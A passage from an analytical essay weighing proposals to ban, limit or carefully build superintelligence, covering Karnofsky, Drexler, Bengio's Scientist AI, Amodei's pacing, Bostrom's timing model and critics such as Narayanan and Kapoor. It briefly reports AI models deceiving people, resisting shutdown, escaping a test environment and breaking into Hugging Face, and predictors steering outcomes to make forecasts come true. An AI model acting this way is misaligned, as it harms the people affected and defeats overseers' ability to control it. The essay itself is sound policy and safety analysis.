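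In the discussion that followed, Karnofsky pointed out that programmers regularly build interfaces that make complicated software understandable. Yudkowsky cited the winning entry in Netflix's million-dollar competition to predict film ratings. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it made a particular prediction. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good ways of finding out, and neither convinced the other.

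Four years later, Karnofsky gave up part of his position. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had once thought the distinction between tools and agents might explain why experts seemed unworried about AI. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, his longer account, adds that he had not seen any AI researchers use the argument. Developments in AI had also weakened his case. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, looked like a quicker way to build an agent than a tool, and neural networks were very hard to inspect. He still thought building tools had potential, but saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

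The chat models of the early 2020s suggest that both men were partly right. People used them much as Karnofsky had imagined, reading the answer and deciding for themselves what to do. But a chat model lacks the separate first step he proposed, which would give users a scored list of options to examine. Only one part of his proposal remains, the decision not to connect the model to anything it can act on. Developers can easily reverse that decision, and customers often want them to.

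### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, he questioned whether advanced AI needed to be a single system and proposed many separate services, each with a bounded task. He gave translation as an example of a safe service. A translation system might become better than any person at translating and know a great deal about the world, but its job would still end when it had produced the translated text.

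Together, such services could become extremely capable because one of the things they could do is develop new services. Suppose a chemist wants to design better battery materials and no existing service can do it. The work might go like this:

1. One service turns the request into a precise specification.
2. Others collect data, propose designs for a model, and train several candidates.
3. Further services test the candidates and look for faults.
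4. People approve the best one, which becomes available to everyone.

Each new service would make the next request easier to meet, since later services could build on it. Some services would also improve AI research, for example by finding faster training methods, so each round could be quicker than the last. Over time the collection would come close to covering every task people might want done. Drexler argues that general intelligence is, in practice, the ability to develop whatever new capability is needed, which the collection as a whole would have. No single service would need to be general or have a goal beyond its own job.

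Drexler thinks people could stay in charge without slowing this process much. They would watch basic AI research from outside, without having to approve every experiment, and concentrate on what the services did in the world. Services from different sources could check one another, and he argues that secret cooperation between them would be fragile and easy to disrupt.

Drexler also has an answer to Yudkowsky's worry about manipulation. A financial adviser paid according to clients' profits has a reason to pressure them into the most profitable choice, but one paid for accurately forecasting the results of each choice has much less reason to care which they pick. Developers could likewise train AI advisers to forecast accurately. Drexler accepts that competition might still favour systems whose advice people enjoy hearing.

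As Drexler openly says, the whole collection would have superintelligent abilities, so his plan would still create superintelligence even though it avoids building a superintelligent agent. It also depends on AI that improves AI, a process that many supporters of a moratorium particularly want to stop. Drexler acknowledges that the services could help criminals or help people build dangerous agents, and that researchers need to study how to keep agent-like behaviour from emerging in the system as a whole. A ban on superintelligent capability in any form would forbid his services, but a ban on any single model above a certain ability might not cover them.

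Companies have not followed Drexler's design closely. They have put most of their effort into large general-purpose models, which can translate, write programs and do many other tasks without a separate service for each. Developers do combine these models with other software, but the central model is usually far broader than anything his design requires.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio would allow an AI system to be both very general and very intelligent, but would give it no goals. In June 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, to build such a system, which he calls Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) argues that both stages of current training can give a model goals that nobody intended. Developers first train the model to imitate the writing of people, who write in pursuit of all sorts of goals, and then reward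 it for answers that users approve of. The paper argues that the results could range from flattery to deception and resistance to shutdown.

The 2025 design for Scientist AI has two parts. One proposes theories to explain the data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose a doctor asks whether a drug will help a patient, and the system has three theories of how the drug works. On the evidence so far, their probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first is true, the drug has a 90% chance of helping. Under the second the chance is 50%, and under the third it is 20%. The answer weights each prediction by the probability of its theory:

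(0.6 × 0.9) + (0.3 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.71.

A system that relied only on the theory it rated most likely would give an estimate of 90%, which would be overconfident. LawZero's *Research* calls the two parts of the system a generator, which can be inventive in proposing ideas, and a neutral estimator, which can be strict in judging them. It describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goals and the means to act. LawZero tries to increase the intelligence while limiting the goals and the means to act.

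Two features of the training are supposed to keep the system from acquiring goals. The first is a change to the data. If a website claims that a bank is about to fail, the system learns that somebody made the claim, without treating the claim as true. It can then use people's opinions and wishes as evidence without adopting them.

The second feature, which LawZero calls consequence invariance, deals with forecasts that change what they predict. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* lists this among the problems with AI that only answers questions: a system might make the world easier to predict by controlling it. Suppose the bank has a 40% chance of failing if the system publishes a forecast of 40%. If it publishes 99%, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure really does become 99%. Both forecasts match the true probability. But forecasters are often scored by the square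 of their error, and when a forecast equals the true probability p, the average score is p(1 − p). The two forecasts therefore get

0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 and 0.99 × 0.01 ≈ 0.01.

Training that rewarded a system for the accuracy of its published forecasts would teach it to predict a bank run when the prediction itself would start one. LawZero's training method removes that incentive because it never rewards the system for what happens as a result of its answers.

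In July 2026 Bengio's team published a mathematical argument that, under stated conditions, this method is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To cause serious harm, the system would have to give misleading answers in a coordinated way for a long time. Nothing in the training would push it to do this, and the training would penalise the inaccurate probabilities involved. LawZero concludes that accuracy and safety reinforce each other. The argument depends on assumptions that the team has proposed experiments to test, and it covers only the danger that the predictor acquires hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated mistakes or larger agents built around the predictor.

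Those exclusions matter because a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program could query it for the action most likely to achieve some goal, take that action, and repeat. LawZero would have separate code that people can inspect take all actions, with a guardrail to withhold risky answers. That works while LawZero or another careful operator runs the system, but anyone who copied the model could replace the code. LawZero is itself researching how to extend the design to agents.

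By December 2026, LawZero had published theory and experiments but had not demonstrated a working Scientist AI product. One experiment used existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed a sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could often answer perfectly. This is useful evidence about what current models can detect in themselves, but it does not show that Scientist AI works.

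The project has plenty of support for its next stage. It began with $40 million from philanthropists, and in July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker NVIDIA was donating computing to train and test core components. In September, LawZero (2026) announced funding of up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports that the money will help set up a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

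According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic account from November, the first working Scientist AI products should arrive in 2027. They will first be used as a guardrail for other companies' AI, blocking an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. Even an accurate guardrail would sometimes be a nuisance. Suppose an agent takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail stops 99% of the harmful ones and 0.1% of the rest. It would block about ten harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones, and users might press for a looser setting. Using Scientist AI this way also assumes that companies will keep building agents. It might make those agents safer, but it would not replace them.

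### Suleyman's humanist superintelligence

In a November 2025 essay, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced a new team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He wants AI that far exceeds people at solving particular problems while remaining under their control, and he rejects an unlimited, highly autonomous system. Medicine is one of his main examples, and Microsoft has reported that its diagnostic system beats doctors on difficult simulated cases. He also hopes for superhuman help with clean energy and for an AI companion that would support people in everyday life.

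Despite its name, much of this is compatible with refusing to build superintelligence. An AI that far surpassed doctors at medicine but could do little else would still be narrow, and the Statement on Superintelligence would allow it.

Supporters of abstention want a line that no developer may cross, usually backed by law, whereas Suleyman has set a direction for one company, which can decide how to interpret it. He has said that Microsoft would stop developing a system that threatened to escape its control, but Microsoft would judge when that point had come. He also expects humanist systems only to tend towards particular domains, which leaves room for general ones, such as a companion that helps with whatever its user brings up.

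Even medicine is a broad domain. Doctors read research, interpret scans, question patients and persuade them to finish their medication. Microsoft built its diagnostic system by coordinating general-purpose language models that can do many other jobs, so the system is limited to medicine because of how the company uses them.

### What each design limits

| Design | Subject matter | Agency | Capability |
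|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's tool AI | Limited if autonomy and capability are both high | Limited if generality and capability are both high | Limited if autonomy and generality are both high |
| Karnofsky's tool | No limit | The system reports but does not act | No limit |
| Drexler's services | Limited for each service, but not for the whole | Agents are allowed for bounded tasks | No limit |
| Bengio's Scientist AI | No limit | No goals and few means of acting | No limit |
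| Suleyman's humanist superintelligence | Usually limited to a domain | Limited by human control | No limit within the domain |

Only Aguirre would limit overall capability, and his caps on computing would do so more directly than the three-property rule. The other four would allow superhuman performance, at least in some areas.

A law that permitted only narrow AI would allow most of Drexler's individual services and some of Suleyman's medical systems. It would forbid Karnofsky's tool AGI and Bengio's Scientist AI, since both are meant to answer questions on any subject. A law against autonomous systems would allow those two but ban driverless cars.

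The choice also depends on why someone wants to avoid superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares fear an AI with the wrong aims. A system with no aims would remove that danger, if anyone could build one and stop others from turning it into an agent. Such a system would do less to address Aguirre's fear that people will gradually hand over their decisions, because governments could come to depend on even a perfectly honest predictor.

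## The case for building superintelligence under control

Many people who think that superintelligence could cause extinction still want somebody to build it. They argue that it could save so many lives that delay would be deadly, and that developers can learn to align AI by working on successive generations of models. They also argue that it is better for a careful developer to build it than a careless one, and that a worldwide ban would require dangerous surveillance powers. Developers could still build it without moving as fast as possible, and some of the people building the most advanced models now say that the industry is moving too fast.

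### Slowing down without stopping

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September 2026, argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. But Amodei also wanted companies to slow down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that a more capable version of the agents that broke into Hugging Face could do catastrophic damage.

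Under Amodei's proposal, which he calls "pacing", developers would keep training new models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Leicht (2026) objected in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what this would mean in practice. Two weeks later, Amodei (2026) outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would require companies to assess the risks of each new leading model, submit to outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

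The waiting period is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what it does. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Anthropic has started with a weaker version of the rule. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new leading model in this way. Anthropic has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

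In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates how much time these measures would add. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. The forecasts are very uncertain, but all these delays are much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk. The power to block models might add more time, depending on how the government used it.

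Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He wants companies to pause AI research now while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström supposes that six more generations of models would put AI beyond anyone's control. Six waits of 14 days would then postpone the disaster by only 84 days. He points out that Anthropic could abandon the project instead.

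OpenAI proposes a different kind of limit in *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI supports building smarter AI but would cap how far superintelligence exceeds people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the cap could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman accept that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Aguirre makes a similar argument, although he would stop much earlier.

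### Lives lost to delay

A simple illustration shows how much a delay might cost. About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year:

60 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7%.

If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to the deaths of about 7% of the people now alive. If the only aim is to save as many of them as possible, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 7 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 3%.

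That figure depends on what superintelligence could do and on whose lives count.

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that would justify a ten-year delay |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence prevents all deaths | 7 points |
| It prevents half of them | 3.5 points |
| It prevents all deaths until people reach an ordinary old age, and years of life are what count | About 2 points |
| Everyone would live another 1,400 years, and years of life are what count | 7 points |
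| 800 billion future people count as much as people alive now | 0.07 points |

The third row assumes that each person who dies during the delay loses ten years of life, since most of them are old, and that the average person would lose 40 years to extinction. The required cut is therefore a quarter of 7 points. If everyone could live another 1,400 years, an 80-year-old would lose as much by dying as a child would, so the required cut would again be 7 points.

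In the last row, the delay still leads to about 600 million deaths, but extinction would also prevent 800 billion people from being born, so a very small cut in the risk outweighs those deaths. In these examples, doubts about medicine change the answer by a factor of up to four, while the moral question of whether to count future people changes it a hundredfold.

### Bostrom's model of when to launch

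In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) works out the case based on the interests of people now alive in much more detail. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Surgery might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease eventually will. He argues that never building superintelligence isn't safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day.

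Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He takes the average person to have 40 years left. If superintelligence cured ageing, people of every age might have the low death rate of healthy 20-year-olds, and they would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives a longer expected life when

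(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%.

The 97% limit depends on the extreme lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% figure also depends on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom considers a discount rate of 3% a year elsewhere in the paper, and applying it here lowers the limit to about 44%.

In practice people could also wait while researchers made the launch safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p and falls at a steady rate r. Before the launch, people die at a rate m₀ of 1 in 40 a year, and after a successful one at a rate m₁ of 1 in 1,400. The delay that gives the longest expected life is

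t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)],

or no delay if the result is negative. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | None | 1.6 years |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

Waiting achieves little when safety research is slow, and when it is fast, most of the work is soon done. The long delays therefore mostly occur when research moves at a moderate pace or the initial risk is very high.

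These delays are short partly because, in the model, launching can be the best choice even when the risk is high. In the middle column, the best time to launch is as soon as the risk falls to 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people would die that year before they could benefit.

That calculation overstates deaths in the near future. The model converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, more than three times the real rate of 0.7%. Most deaths come later, as people grow old. With the real rate, the same formula would delay the launch until the risk fell to about 6%, although that threshold would rise as today's population aged.

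Bostrom acknowledges that better medicine could also justify a longer wait. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years without superintelligence, waiting 50 years would harm them less than waiting ten years does now. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if AGI is still decades away. People who favour narrow AI hope it could bring such a breakthrough sooner.

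They can also object to the comparison with surgery. A patient decides whether to have an operation, but a company that launched superintelligence would decide for everyone, including people who would rather wait. Bostrom himself notes that the old, sick and poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable, and that giving extra weight to the worst-off would probably make the best wait even shorter. That may be a fair way to weigh people's interests, but it doesn't give a company permission to take the risk on everyone else's behalf.

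In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom's advice is more qualified. He recommends moving quickly until AGI is possible and then being ready to pause before using it widely, often for months or a few years. He also says that the models do not by themselves support any particular policy, and the forum version of the paper opens with a note warning readers not to fixate on the numbers.

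### The same choice when future people count

Bostrom reached a very different answer in "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper that also counted people who might live in the future. He argued that an advanced civilisation could support an enormous population across many galaxies, so each year of delay prevents a vast number of good lives. But because those galaxies will last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would waste less than 1% of the time available, whereas extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

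Launching superintelligence before the risk from AI reaches zero can be safer than waiting, because something else might destroy humanity first. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to launch is when another year of research would reduce the risk from AI by only as much as the wait would add to the risk from other causes.

Suppose that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, that a successful superintelligence would remove them, and that research cuts the risk from AI by a tenth each year. Once the risk from AI falls to 1%, another year of research lowers it by only 0.1 percentage points, which is no more than the risk from other dangers during that year, so there is no longer any reason to wait. It would take nearly 30 years to reach that point from a risk of 20%. Bostrom's formula for people now alive gives a wait of eight months from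 the same starting point.

Someone who cares about future generations has a strong reason to favour a long moratorium, even if superintelligence would bring everything its supporters hope for. Still, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. If other dangers were large, demanding near-certainty would be hard to defend, whether or not one cares about future generations.

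### Learning from successive models

Amodei thinks developers can reduce the risk through how they train, test and monitor their models. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time could not scheme or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models can deceive people and break into computers, so he thinks researchers can learn much more from them.

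Supporters of a moratorium can accept all of this. If training of stronger models halted, researchers could still study today's models and would have more time to do so. The value of experiments on current models is therefore a reason to slow down rather than to build the next generation.

Bostrom gives a better reason to continue development. He expects safety research to advance fastest in the first weeks and months after developers have a system capable of AGI, because they can then study the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like. If he is right, a pause just before launch would achieve more than a pause of the same length today.

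The difficulty is that somebody would have to build the dangerous system in order to study it, and then keep it contained. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment. Tests might also reveal little. In one version of Bostrom's model, a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe has a 20% chance of failing each test. If its risk stayed the same, it would pass three tests in a row about half the time:

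0.8³ ≈ 51%.

A system with a 10% risk would pass all three tests 73% of the time. Three passes would therefore barely help distinguish it from a safer one, although repeated failures would expose a very dangerous system. The developer would also have to be willing to delay the launch if the results were bad, perhaps with a competitor close behind.

### Careful and careless developers

If superintelligence is coming anyway, it matters who builds it. *Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026), an essay sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, argues that safety takes money and time, which a company can spare only if it has a lead. If the leading companies stopped, those behind would catch up and take greater risks. Decker also thinks that AI will have no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years.

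Amodei adds that a careful company can improve its competitors' safety practices. When new employees joined Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and believes overall risk is lower than it would be without Anthropic.

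He also admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. An illustration shows why this matters. Suppose that a careful company's superintelligence would carry a 5% risk of catastrophe and a careless company's a 20% risk, and that each is equally likely to finish first. The overall risk is

(0.5 × 5%) + (0.5 × 20%) = 12.5%.

If the careful company withdrew, the risk would rise to 20%. But suppose competition between the two leaves both with less time for safety, raising the careful company's risk to 15% and the other's to 30%. The overall risk would then be 22.5%, and the careful company would have done better to stay out.

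Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has encouraged others to race towards both superintelligence and better safety practices, and that even its own safety practices are far from good enough. Amodei accepts that a company can influence others without being in the lead, so Anthropic could give up some of its lead and keep some of its influence.

In November, the writer Scott Alexander defended the careful companies in a widely discussed essay against asking them to stop alone. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him as saying that his first choice is a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies most concerned about alignment. The dispute is about what to do if neither happens. *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik Buterin, 2026) describes Alexander's fallback: the careful companies would get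 as far ahead as they could, use their lead to work on safety, and release their system just before a reckless rival caught up.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies that this is in practice the same plan openly domineering technologists favour. Any group that believes it is the good side can use it to justify going faster. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar worry about Amodei, whose company was winning the race when he proposed rules for it. Even sincere companies face commercial pressure, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

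A company can also pause temporarily instead of racing or shutting down. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that one leading company stop work on more capable models, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if the others did not follow. It would lose some ground but find out whether its competitors were willing to stop. This largely answers the argument that careless developers would take the lead, at least for a short pause. It does less to answer the fear that a hostile state would get ahead, because that depends on how states behave.

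### The powers needed to enforce a ban

A ban that covered only some countries or companies might leave development to the others. Bostrom therefore expects that a lasting ban would need strict enforcement everywhere, and warns that this enforcement could push the world towards totalitarianism. Kurzweil had made the same objection to Joy's proposal.

Enforcement would probably become more intrusive over time. Suppose that better methods halve the computing needed to train a given model each year. A training run that now takes 10,000 chips would take about ten chips after ten years:

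10,000 ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 10.

Inspectors can find a data centre with 10,000 chips without watching ordinary people, but they would struggle to find ten chips in a cupboard. To stop training from becoming possible on so few chips, governments could restrict research that reduces the computing power needed for training, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. Governments would then have to police what scientists study and publish, which is much closer to what opponents of a ban fear.

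Abstainers have a good argument that a ban could be enforced in the near term without totalitarian powers. The most advanced training still takes place in a few enormous data centres, and governments already inspect nuclear plants without becoming totalitarian. Bostrom himself thinks that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside companies and let the government stop a training run, so building superintelligence carefully requires intrusive powers too.

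Superintelligence could itself make tyranny easier. A government with obedient AI could read every citizen's messages and would need fewer soldiers and officials willing to carry out its orders. Someone who fears authoritarian rule therefore has to compare the power a ban would give inspectors with the power superintelligence would give its owners. A ban that exempted the armed forces could create both dangers, and Bostrom lists such an exemption among the ways a pause might go wrong.

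The objection is weak against a few years of inspecting large data centres, but strong against a ban that lasts for generations while the necessary computing becomes cheap. Abstainers would need to slow that progress without controlling scientific research in general, or use the early years to make superintelligence safe enough to build.

### The loss from a permanent ban

A ban could also last too long. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a world where people survive but never develop the technology that would let them flourish. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a similar definition in *The Precipice* (2020). One of his examples is a civilisation that gives up all further technological progress and so is helpless when a natural disaster eventually threatens to destroy it.

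If superintelligence were the only way to cure ageing, protect people from other dangers or settle other star systems, forbidding it forever would sacrifice most of what the future could hold. On these accounts the loss might be comparable to extinction, even though nobody would notice a disaster. But a ban would still allow people to develop other technology, including narrow AI, so the loss would be smaller if they could achieve most of those things without superintelligence.

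Few abstainers ask for a permanent ban, but Bostrom thinks a temporary one might become permanent. A campaign that stigmatised superintelligence could make it politically impossible to resume development, and under a worldwide ban no country would be able to show that superintelligence was safe. People might also keep postponing the launch, since those in charge might usually be healthy enough to wait a few more decades, and so might their successors.

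A moratorium could guard against this by ending on a fixed date unless governments renewed it. But it might then lapse before anyone had solved alignment. Someone who counts future people should normally fear that more than a ban that lasts too long, because a later generation can lift a ban but cannot reverse extinction. A permanent ban would be the right choice if Yampolskiy is correct that nobody can ever control a superintelligence, since people would be giving up only benefits they could never have obtained safely.

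## The case that a ban aims at the wrong target

People who would forbid superintelligence and people who would build it carefully both assume that it is a definite thing and that somebody might soon make it. Some critics reject these assumptions. They claim that superintelligence is impossible, that it is a long way off, or that it is the wrong thing to regulate. Critics often make these claims together, but each needs a separate answer, because someone who expects AI to surpass people within a few years can still think that a ban on "superintelligence" would be a bad law.

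### Capability and power

The most influential of these critics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people remained in charge. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that the usual concept of superintelligence is incoherent because there is no single scale of intelligence for comparing people and machines.

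Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to talk about capability and power. Capability is what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power is its ability to change the world around it. People would lose control of AI only if capable systems also gained a great deal of power. Researchers who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could prevent this, so they try to give AI the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on keeping power away from AI. An AI that plans a hospital's drug orders, for example, needs no access to the hospital's bank account. Their methods include making a program's actions reversible and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it exceeds a set limit, and most come from older kinds of engineering.

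But a capable system may gain power that nobody gave it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Keeping power from capable systems works only while people's defences improve as fast as AI's ability to defeat them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that AI will far outperform people who use AI. They think that what people can do depends much more on their knowledge and tools than on their biology. In his July 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says that a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent. He also argues that many tasks have limits that no intelligence can overcome. For example, nobody will ever forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny differences in the atmosphere grow too quickly.

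The two researchers concede that chess is different, since a player with a chess engine can hardly do better than copy its moves. They expect few important tasks to be like chess, and made two testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI forecasters have since become about as accurate as professionals. This fits the prediction if both are close to the limit of what anyone can foresee, but a clear lead for AI would contradict it.

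### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, however fast the research goes. After someone invents a better model, companies have to build products with it, customers have to adopt them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electricity barely affected productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines.

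Early figures for AI fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, the gain across the economy was at most

0.25 × 3.5% ≈ 0.9%.

People use AI much more now, but unreliable results still limit its use. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time might always succeed at the same seven tasks in ten, so a company can give it those seven. Or it might fail unpredictably at any of the ten, which makes it almost useless without supervision. Narayanan's team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy had risen sharply, while reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

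A mathematical breakthrough or a high test score does not refute this argument, because the argument concerns what happens after a model exists. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that they found it strange that some people had moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5.

Slow diffusion is less reassuring about the dangers that worry supporters of a ban. An AI company can use a new model to help build the next one without waiting for hospitals and law firms to adopt it. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that AI's effects may be gradual only at first. Narayanan partly agrees, and now says his framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, perhaps through recursive self-improvement.

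### Miotti and Kaplan in Persuasion

Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (June 2026), he argued that no technical solution is in sight that would keep people in control of AI vastly more capable than they are. He wanted countries to prohibit superintelligence at home and use sanctions and export controls against anyone who tried to build it. He thought they could enforce this because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips and the data centres are large enough to see from space.

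Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, which Persuasion published in July under the line "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." He disputed three assumptions he thought the case for a ban relied on.

The first is that people can measure intelligence and compare it between humans and machines. Kaplan considers intelligence a subjective judgement, like beauty. He is right that no single number measures it, but a government can still test whether a system writes better software or breaks into more computers than any person.

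He also denies that AI could improve itself without limit. Suppose a programmer cuts a browser's loading time from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second. The improvement has to stop somewhere, since the browser can't load a page before the user asks for it, but the browser is already a hundred times faster. AI must have limits too, but they could be far above human ability.

Finally, Kaplan argues that computers have no goals except those people give them, and notes that the agents at Hugging Face simply reported their results when they finished. That is a good answer to the fear that a machine will come to hate people on its own, but not to the worry that a system will pursue an assigned goal by means its owners would have forbidden.

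Kaplan's slogan is wrong as a general rule. Britain banned human reproductive cloning in 2001, although nobody had cloned a person. But Parliament could name the act it was forbidding: placing in a woman an embryo created other than by fertilisation. Kaplan's more serious objection is that no test distinguishes superintelligence from today's AI, or research that leads to it from research that doesn't. He concludes that an effective ban would have to stop all related research and withdraw the leading models from sale. He would rather regulate what people do with AI.

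### Newport on the harm done by the pursuit

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, agrees with Kaplan that the fear of superintelligence is misplaced, but wants governments to intervene against the companies pursuing it. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (September 2026), he says that OpenAI and Anthropic have no idea how to build such a machine. He thinks their belief in it makes them reckless, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the damage they do along the way. He compares OpenAI's hacking test to sending a fleet of experimental driverless cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a navigation contest.

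Newport expects more computer attacks from these companies, but not extinction. He points out that some of the most impressive AI, including systems that study proteins and drive cars, has little to do with large language models. Governments could therefore restrain the two companies without stopping AI progress in general. Later that month, in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, Newport (2026) complained that Amodei had listed the harms his own company's research might cause and then asked the government to slow potential competitors.

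This gives supporters of narrow AI an argument that doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible, but it suggests a different law from the one they want. A ban on superintelligence would have allowed OpenAI's test, which used models far short of superintelligence, but a safety rule for dangerous experiments might not have.

### The three claims after the results of 2026

Whether superintelligence is possible is still an open question. One of Newport's readers argues that it is impossible, because Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. But the usual definition requires only that a machine greatly outperform people across nearly all cognitive tasks, and people can't answer every question either. The natural limits that Narayanan describes are real, but they show only that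 a superintelligence would be unable to do some things.

The claim that superintelligence is distant has held up much worse. O'Shaughnessy (2023) suggested in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* that data and money might run short, and noted that driverless cars had yet to pay off. Waymo's cars now carry paying passengers, and AI has kept improving rapidly. In July 2026, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196* that by late November, Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

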